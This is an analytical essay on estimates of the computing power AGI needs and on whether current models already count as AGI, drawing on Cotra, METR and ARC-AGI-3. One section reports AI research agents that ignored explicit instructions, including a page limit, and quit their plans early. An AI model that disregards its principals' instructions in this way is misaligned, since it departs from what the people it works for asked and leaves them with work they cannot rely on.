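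Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a similar figure. Their median estimate was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for an AGI five years after its first demonstration. However, Byrnes thought the AGI they had in mind was much less capable than his.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave a much lower estimate than Byrnes, suggesting that a superintelligence could probably fit a human-level mind on a 286, a computer chip from 1982. Byrnes doubted this, because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and even a few operations on every pixel of a live video would be too much for it. The video objection also applies to McCarthy's claim about the computers of the 1970s, unless an AGI can do without vision.

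Byrnes and Cannell disagree mainly about how far an AGI program could depart from the brain's design. Cannell's figures are more realistic if it has to stay close, but Byrnes's could be right if researchers find the principles behind the brain's methods. Byrnes thought that if he was wrong, the most likely reason would be that researchers had missed one of those principles and made up for it with brute force.

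The difference between these estimates matters less for a slow demonstration. A gaming PC with 100 terabytes of disks that together read 5 gigabytes per second would need 20,000 seconds to read the data for each second of Cannell's model's operation, so a five-minute conversation would take about ten weeks. If every neuron needed its own deep neural network, at 10²¹ FLOP/s in total, the arithmetic alone for that conversation would take the same PC 115 years.

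## Forecasts of the computing power needed for AGI

For a quarter of a century, Moravec estimated how much computation AGI needs and forecast when computers would supply it. His estimate grew each time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls comparing the brain's switching operations with a computer's and getting about 10¹² operations per second, a figure he first wrote up in 1974. AI researchers' computers were then a million times slower, and people thought the estimate horribly pessimistic.

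Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* raised the figure to 10¹³ operations per second. According to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the book predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive around the same time. Yudkowsky says supercomputers reached it in 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator had already passed 3 × 10¹³ in 2002.

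The figure rose again, to 10¹⁴, with Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. He scaled it up from his estimate for the retina:

1. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10¹⁴.

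He checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue's chips did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that share. If it were 1/3,000, the same reasoning would put the brain at about 10¹⁶ instructions per second.

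The fastest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of his target. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he didn't expect anyone to use one for work that any person could do. He therefore estimated when a $1,000 computer would be fast enough. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. By extending this trend, he estimated that $1,000 computers would reach his target in the 2020s.

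Moravec's forecast for computing speed was very close. The RTX 4090, the graphics card in Byrnes's gaming PC, went on sale in 2022 and almost reaches 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, although the card alone costs more than $1,000. Moravec's forecast for memory was much worse. He expected a machine to have about one byte for every instruction per second, or 10¹⁴ bytes, and the card has about 1/4,000 of that.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used a higher estimate of the computing power needed. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would reach the brain's 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2023. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ operations per second, expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020, and predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The RTX 4090 is about 120 times too slow to reach 10¹⁶.

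Moravec and Kurzweil both extrapolated a long and well-documented trend in the price of computing. They had much weaker evidence that the right software would appear at about the same time as the hardware. Moravec expected companies to train robots on factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, but he had no way to tell whether that would be enough.

### Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors

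The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy. It estimates how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020. A model is transformative in this sense if many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Transformative AI isn't the same as AGI, but people often use Cotra's forecast as one for AGI.

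She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. There are several ways to answer, so she used six anchors and gave each a weight. The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's guide to her report.

| Anchor | What training would take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
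| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within 1,000 to a million seconds (12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within a million to a billion seconds (32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

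She kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all six are much too low.

The evolution anchor assumes that about 10²¹ creatures with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years, but Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times higher. One reason is that things people build tend to be less efficient than their counterparts in nature. Another is that a lower median would have implied that roughly the amount of computation DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, was quite likely to be enough.

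The three anchors with horizons have the most weight, 65 percent between them. They use this formula:

**training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × length of one horizon × number of horizons**

A second of experience is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. Cotra estimated that the model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for the cruder designs of 2020. She then estimated the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Existing networks used between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they ran, and she thought a transformative model would need to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, it could have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters, and she centered her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴. Larger networks need more training examples, so the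 number of parameters determines the number of horizons.

The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that plans a company's strategy. If training takes 10¹⁴ horizons, it requires 10³⁰ FLOP when each horizon lasts one second and 10³⁹ FLOP when each lasts a billion seconds. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

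To convert FLOP into dates, she assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years. She also assumed that after 2025 the most anyone would spend on a training run would double every two years, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. According to Epoch AI, this gave about an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

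Cotra acknowledged that the weights, the horizon and the allowance for crude designs are all guesses. But her method shows that some of these guesses have little effect on the forecast date. When available computation multiplies every year, even an enormous difference in the amount required shifts the date by only a few decades.

### Why the date moved

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, says that Cotra's report correctly foresaw the importance of computing power but that its headline date was about 20 years too late. The retrospective relies on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, which compared the assumptions of Cotra and a later forecaster with Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025. They expected effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold per year, but it grew about 10.7-fold per year.

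OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. If effective compute grew from there at a constant rate, it would reach the anchors' medians in these years:

| Anchor | Median FLOP | At 3.6-fold per year | At 10.7-fold per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10³² | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
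| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates were later than the third column suggests, because she expected growth to slow after 2025. The highest and lowest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹³, but at the faster rate they are only 12 years apart. That rate can't continue indefinitely, because spending would reach the limits of the world economy.

Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Better algorithms had made training about 3 times as efficient each year, while Cotra had assumed 1.3 times. Her main evidence was a study of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. That amount fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years because she suspected that researchers make faster progress on a narrow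 benchmark than on a whole transformative system. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that included AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's and got 2030. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the match between this date and current opinion as encouraging, but such a match doesn't test the forecast. The growth rates are measured, but the computing power needed for AGI is as uncertain as it was in 2020.

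Even published measurements of algorithmic progress range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold per year. These include estimates from December 2025 by Ho and colleagues in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Suppose that AGI would take 10³⁵ FLOP to train with today's methods. After five years of 3-fold annual progress, it would take 4 × 10³² FLOP, which Colossus 2 would need about 11,000 years to perform. After five years of 60-fold annual progress, it would take 10²⁶ FLOP, which the same machine could perform in little more than a day.

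Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. According to the retrospective, measured progress varies by an order of magnitude depending on whether researchers choose an easy task, where they have already found the simple improvements, or a hard one. It also depends on whether developers are matching an ability that another model already has, since they can then train on that model's output and copy methods known to work. Developers of the first AGI can't do that, so the highest estimates probably exaggerate how fast the computing power it needs is falling.

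### Forecasting without the algorithm

Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to forecast the date of AGI from computing power. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these, and he argues that ignorance of either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast.

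He compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that AGI would arrive in the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. We can see that this would be silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He expects that forecasting AGI from the brain's computing power would look just as silly if we knew how brains and the first AGI use computation.

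A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things in parallel, whereas a chip can do a billion steps one after another in the same second. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally possible. Yudkowsky concludes that a good enough programmer could build a mind that uses fewer operations per second than the brain does. That seems likely, and it is compatible with Carlsmith's estimate, which is not a minimum.

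Yudkowsky also objects to assuming that better algorithms reduce the computation needed at a steady rate. He calculates that, at Cotra's rate, the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, with only 8 to 16 times as much computation. But researchers in 2006 didn't know how to train very deep networks, so the extra computation wouldn't have helped. This is a good argument against extending such a rate across a change of method. It has mattered less since 2020 than he expected, because developers have kept improving the same broad method. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds no change large enough to disrupt the measured trends.

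In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the criticisms. He doesn't expect anyone to build transformative AI with a single giant training run. He agrees that computing power probably isn't the only obstacle, because developers also need suitable data and ways for a model to practise difficult tasks. A breakthrough could also make enormous training runs unnecessary.

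He uses the anchors to decide which probabilities are reasonable. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060, because on Cotra's figures companies could by then afford some of the largest training runs anyone can imagine needing, and researchers would have had 40 years to deal with the other obstacles. He would normally translate that into a probability of 60 to 65 percent, but he lowered it to 50 because he thinks a claim this large carries a burden of proof. He could sympathise with anything from 25 to 75 percent. He puts the probability at two in three by 2100 and at least 10 percent by 2036, though he finds it hard to see how anyone could justify more than 50 percent for the earlier date.

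Yudkowsky denied that the anchors provide even a loose upper bound. Such a bound assumes that the method would work with enough computation, and he thought it probably wouldn't. He expected GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained in the same way, to level off at roughly the ability one might expect of GPT-4.

Models have since far surpassed the real GPT-4, which counts against his pessimism about scaling. This doesn't fully test his prediction, though, because it was about the original method. Developers have also changed the design, trained models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and let them do more computation before they reply.

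Karnofsky has the better case on the narrower point. The brain is an example of a general intelligence running, but no comparable example shows that 10³⁷ FLOP is enough to train one, so his bound is a judgement about what researchers could achieve with plentiful computation and several decades, not a mathematical limit. Faster algorithmic progress seriously weakens Cotra's median estimate but not Karnofsky's claim about 2060, because AGI could arrive early without contradicting an upper bound. It does weaken his 50 percent ceiling on the probability of AGI by 2036, which assumed that the largest training runs would remain unaffordable until later.

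### Replacing the specification with a judge

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to estimate the training requirement without using the brain. Their method, the Direct Approach, relies on scaling laws. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one to the results of many training runs of language models:

**loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28**

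- **Loss** measures how badly the model predicts the next token in human text.
- **N** is the number of parameters.
- **D** is the number of tokens in the training data.
- **1.69** is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because people could have continued the text in more than one way.

The last two terms are the avoidable loss. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its avoidable loss under the formula is about 0.25. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla. Making N and D both ten times larger requires 100 times as much computation and halves the avoidable loss.

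Barnett and Besiroglu connected this number to a test in which a judge reads a text and decides whether a person or the model wrote it. An ideal judge knows exactly how likely each of them is to write any given token. When the text is human, each token gives this judge evidence equal, on average, to the avoidable loss. To go from 50 to 99 percent sure, the judge needs 4.6 units of evidence, which takes about 19 tokens against Chinchilla and about 37 against a model with half the avoidable loss.

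If the judge can't tell the model's work from a person's over the whole length of a scientific paper, the model can presumably write papers as well as scientists do. A real judge would need more text than an ideal one, so Barnett and Besiroglu allowed for that too. Hoffmann's formula gives these requirements for a text of 10,000 tokens, about the length of a paper:

| Text a real judge needs, compared with an ideal judge | Training FLOP |
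|---|---|
| 50 times as much | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 10 times as much | 3 × 10³⁵ |
| The same amount | 2 × 10⁴² |

The Direct Approach avoids having to define intelligence, but its estimate depends on the judge's skill, which alone changes the computing requirement by a factor of several hundred billion. The result of Turing's imitation game also depends on who is judging.

Barnett and Besiroglu intended the result as an upper bound, since a model might learn to do science with less computation than it takes to imitate the text of papers almost perfectly. The bound holds only if the scaling law does. Even the first row's figure is almost ten million times the computation used for Chinchilla, and training at that scale would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ tokens of data. Nobody has checked the scaling law anywhere near that scale. Doing experiments is also a large part of science, and a judge who sees only the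 text can't tell whether the experiments it describes took place.

### Computing power as a cost

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the chance at 0.4 percent, using a demanding definition. By 2043, AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and companies must have deployed it on a large scale. An expensive AGI or a slow demonstration of one would not count.

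They estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure, and thought it 80 percent likely that an AGI would need within a factor of 10,000 of this. They judged that current hardware did about 100,000 times less computation per dollar and per watt than a brain, and expected it to improve by no more than a factor of 100 within 15 years. Combining these estimates, they gave a 16 percent chance that an AGI would cost less than $25 an hour to run.

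Assuming 40 percent utilisation, Colossus 2 could run one copy of an AGI at human speed if the brain's computing power is estimated at 10²¹ FLOP/s. With an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it could run about a million copies, if memory allowed.

However, hardware isn't the main reason for their low total. They multiplied ten probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded:

- 60 percent for the necessary algorithms
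- 40 percent for a way to make AI learn faster than people do
- 16 percent for the cost of running it
- 60 percent for cheap and capable robots
- 46 percent for building enough chips and power stations
- 70, 90, 70, 90 and 95 percent for avoiding derailment by regulation, delay caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and severe depressions

Setting the two hardware steps to 100 percent raises the total only to about 5 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but reply that every step is necessary and that they adjusted each one for the success of the others. Even so, small errors in the same direction compound quickly. Raising all ten probabilities by a fifth, up to a maximum of 100 percent, makes the result almost five times as large. Their result carefully combines guesses, and the guess about the brain is among the most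 pessimistic published.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, takes the amount of computation needed to automate all work as an input, which users can vary over many orders of magnitude. It assumes that companies can automate a growing share of work as the effective compute for training and running AI increases. Automation raises output, and the economy invests some of that output in more chips and research. An optional setting lets simulated investors start out unsure how much computation full automation needs and revise their beliefs as they see what AI can do.

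GATE can therefore show what would follow from a requirement of 10³⁰ or 10⁴⁰ FLOP, but it is not evidence for either figure. Epoch AI, which developed GATE, acknowledges that the model leaves out the supply and quality of training data. It also acknowledges that the model reduces algorithmic progress to a single number, although an improvement may help more at one scale of computation than at another.

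### Extrapolating ability instead of computation

METR has popularised a way to forecast AI progress without estimating how much compute AGI needs. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mainly in software, and then have AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. A model with a one-hour horizon may take only minutes to do a task that takes a person an hour.

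In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and just over three and a half hours for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days across all models since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20 percent reduction delays a forecast by only a month.

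METR then ran out of tasks long enough to measure newer models reliably. In March 2026, it evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it said that its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. To measure longer horizons, it would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each new task.

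Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in May 2026, using the stricter standard of completing a task 80 percent of the time. The table below starts from a 16-hour horizon in March 2026 and shows how long it would take to reach longer horizons at three rates.

| Doubling time | One month of work (167 hours) | One year of work (2,000 hours) |
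|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 4 months | 14 months | 2.3 years |
| 196 days | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |

These dates differ by only two years, far less than the decades between Cotra's anchors. The method starts from abilities that models have already shown, so it doesn't need a theory of how much computation intelligence takes. But it assumes that the causes of past progress will continue. Much of that progress has come from rapid growth in computation, so the horizon would probably grow more slowly if spending on computation slowed.

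A forecast based on time horizons also has to specify how long a horizon AGI would need. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, that AI would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months to begin seriously improving itself. The article argues that AGI probably doesn't need a horizon of years, because people can divide most long projects into shorter tasks. But someone has to decide how to divide the project, notice when the plan is failing and remember why earlier attempts went wrong. Unless someone could catch and correct its mistakes, a model with a 50% chance of completing each month's work would have only about one chance in 4,000 of getting through a year without a failure.

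The retrospective also uses METR's results to rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, because models can already do tasks that take people more than a few seconds. This confuses two kinds of horizon. METR measures how long a task the finished model can do, whereas Cotra asked how much experience it takes to tell during training whether a change has helped. She expected the second to be much shorter than the first in some cases. For example, a model that handles customer-service calls could learn most of what it needs by predicting the next word, even if the calls last several minutes. If models that learned largely from short-term feedback can now do many hours of work, that is evidence for her lower-compute anchors.

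## Whether today's systems already are the demonstration

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He was talking about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, which he said was trained on 100,000 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

Huang sells those chips, so he has a financial interest in the claim. If he is right, though, the argument that existing machines could demonstrate AGI slowly is out of date, because they already run it fast enough for people to pay for it.

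### Four definitions applied to the same systems

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) had reached Huang's conclusion seven months earlier. Their comment article in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued that the language models of the day were already generally intelligent. Tim Dettmers, who studies how to run AI models efficiently, took the opposite view in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), predicting that AGI will never arrive in the form people usually imagine.

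They don't mean the same thing by AGI. The table applies their definitions, and two others, to the evidence from 2025 and 2026.

| Whose definition | What an AGI must do | Have current systems done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, though not perfectly | Yes, in their view |
| ARC Prize | Learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | In one set of games |
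| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in ten groups of mental abilities | GPT-5 did not, with 57 percent |
| Dettmers | Everything people do, including physical work | No |

Only the last two definitions could exclude a system for being slow, because Hendrycks and colleagues give marks for speed and much physical work has deadlines. Chen and colleagues don't regard speed as a defining quality of intelligence. ARC Prize measures efficiency mainly by how much experience a system needs. The games in its current test advance only when the player moves, so a machine that took a year over each turn would get the same score.

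### Judging intelligence by what a system does

Chen and colleagues don't rely on a single test. Erika Johnson, who described their argument for the University of California, explains that they use three levels of evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
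- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

They think the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly everyone. For the first level, Johnson cites an experiment from March 2025 in which people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73 percent of the time, more often than they judged the real people to be human. Turing had predicted a rate of at least 30 percent.

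The article's opponents mostly object to judging intelligence by behavior at all. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes Chen and colleagues' defense of the practice. They point out that we infer other people's understanding from conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads, and they think the same standard should apply to machines.

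The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in the comments that we also know something about how other people produce their answers. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing imitations. He also raised Ned Block's example of a giant table of conversations, which would give sensible answers without thinking.

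Maudlin is right that good answers aren't the only relevant evidence. But no real machine could use such a table, and he says his point is conceptual. That point matters if AGI requires a particular kind of inner process, but not if it is defined by the tasks a machine can do.

Another commenter, Kenny Easwaran, thought Turing's view of intelligence as well-suited behavior presumably included speed. If so, a universal machine that slowly imitates another might be much less intelligent than the machine it imitates. This agrees with Dennett, but it doesn't count against current language models, which reply faster than people do.

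In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus deny that AGI has arrived. They say that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that claims of success depend on weakening that definition. They also regard language models as increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations, which can produce the right output by a process that fails elsewhere. They make no argument about hardware.

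Their best example compares how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The final verdicts often agreed, so a score based only on them would not have shown how differently people and models handled uncertainty. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers even when the input explicitly mentioned the uncertainty.

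Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. That forecast depends on how quickly companies adopt AI as well as on what AI can do.

They also object that language models lack persistent goals and depend on people to set and check their tasks. Chen and colleagues accept that the models rarely act without a prompt, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which people would still call intelligent if it gave accurate answers only when asked. The comparison works for answering questions but less well for a project that takes weeks, since someone has to notice that a new question needs asking.

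### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how a system copes with unfamiliar situations, using a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The games require only very basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

ARC Prize first tested the games on about 500 members of the public. It set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who finished. A system that tries everything until something works will use far more actions than that.

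On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps nothing between requests except the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning, which ARC Prize can't see, and uses compaction, which condenses a long history.

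With the Standard harness, Astra loses its reasoning after each move and keeps only its notes. The table gives its scores at each reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
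| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the 62.7 percent run. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster with the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels when it kept its reasoning and used compaction. According to The Decoder, Sol had scored 7.8 percent with the official harness, and ARC Prize replied that a standard setup was needed for a fair comparison.

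Reports of Astra's launch often compared its 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and acknowledges that its own coverage made the same mistake. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, still far above Sol's 7.8 percent.

Astra's lower score is better for comparing models, but the higher one seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future AGI should also be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

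The gap between the scores is also evidence about hardware. With reasoning effort set to none, changing the harness raised the same model's score from 35.2 to 96.7 percent. The system had needed a better way to remember what it had been doing, but anyone who saw only the first score might have concluded that it needed a larger model or faster chips.

Using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions. It also observed Astra inventing a compact notation for the position and rules of each game. In a separate setup, Astra could run its own code, which the people ARC Prize tested could not do. It wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added others to deal with guards and moving patrols, and wrote another to check its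 predictions against what happened.

Astra used experience efficiently, but it was not cost-efficient. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. At those rates, the cost of the 99.9 percent run would have paid people for more than 1,000 completed games.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize agrees that Astra has passed this benchmark but writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its stated reason is that the test is narrow. The games always respond to an action in the same way and have fixed goals, unlike most real-world situations.

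### Six days on an unpublished question

Research is a harder test because nobody knows the goal in such detail at the start. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the AI could not look up the answers. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use a computer by itself, tried to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

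One question was how to describe and control the "personas" that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new tabular data no longer resembles what a model was designed to handle. Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional GPU credits, and web access.

The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got 2 and the other got 1. The second agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this "proof by example".

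The agents did all the engineering for their experiments. They repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled the finished papers, although the researchers had to fix one bug in the surrounding software. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

The agents' main failures were in deciding what to do:

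- The personas agent planned to spend up to 48 hours exploring three methods. It stopped after five, when the first showed some basic positive results.
- A program that reviewed the drafts never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research.
- Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.
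- Both ignored explicit instructions, including the nine-page limit.

Neither agent spent half of its $3,000, although both could see how much money and time remained and the researchers had encouraged them to use it. Because the agents stopped early, faster chips would not have helped much. More computation might still help in training, where a model could learn better judgment. The automated reviewers noticed many of the same flaws as the human reviewers, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer could be used to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether these reviewers can recognise a good one.

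Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and got similar results, but they did not test Astra. Most people couldn't write a NeurIPS paper either, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI has reached the level of a typical adult, but it does count against the claim that these models match experts in every area. Some of the failures, such as abandoning a plan on the first day or ignoring a page limit, would also worry an employer who wanted only ordinary competence.

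### Learning on the job and working with hands

People usually get better at a job over a year, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Anything it learns during a task therefore has to go into notes or the text it is currently processing. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on a test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that notes and preserved reasoning can be enough for some kinds of learning. But people attempted about nine of these games in 90 minutes, so each game tests roughly ten minutes of learning. In the six-day research runs, which are closer to real work, the agents lost track of instructions they received at the start. Those runs used a different model, so the comparison is imperfect.

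Developers can also retrain a model on new material. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes a method for training a fairly small model on a company's private code. The training takes only a couple of days on one GPU, or the equivalent, and the resulting model can match or beat the larger one that supplied its training examples. However, someone has to collect the material and start the training, whereas a new employee learns by doing the work.

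Chen and colleagues argue that slow learning doesn't count against AGI, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. That is true of chess skill, but ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns, so the two sides would disagree even if both accepted every test result.

Chen and colleagues also deny that intelligence needs a body. One of their examples is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Commenters on Daily Nous found this unconvincing. Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the cognitive tasks people can do, some of which involve controlling movement. Hawking had spent two decades learning about the world in a healthy body before he became ill. His case shows that someone can stay intelligent after losing most movement, but not that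 a system can learn everything a person knows without ever having acted in the world.

If AGI has to do physical work, language models alone don't qualify. Dettmers insists on this requirement because physical tasks make up the largest part of the economy. He thinks robots will have limited effects because data about the physical world is too expensive to collect. He also thinks specialised machines already do factory work well, and that many of the unsolved tasks, such as stitching sleeves to T-shirts, aren't worth automating. These are opinions rather than test results, and a robot that folded laundry badly and at great expense would still count as a demonstration.

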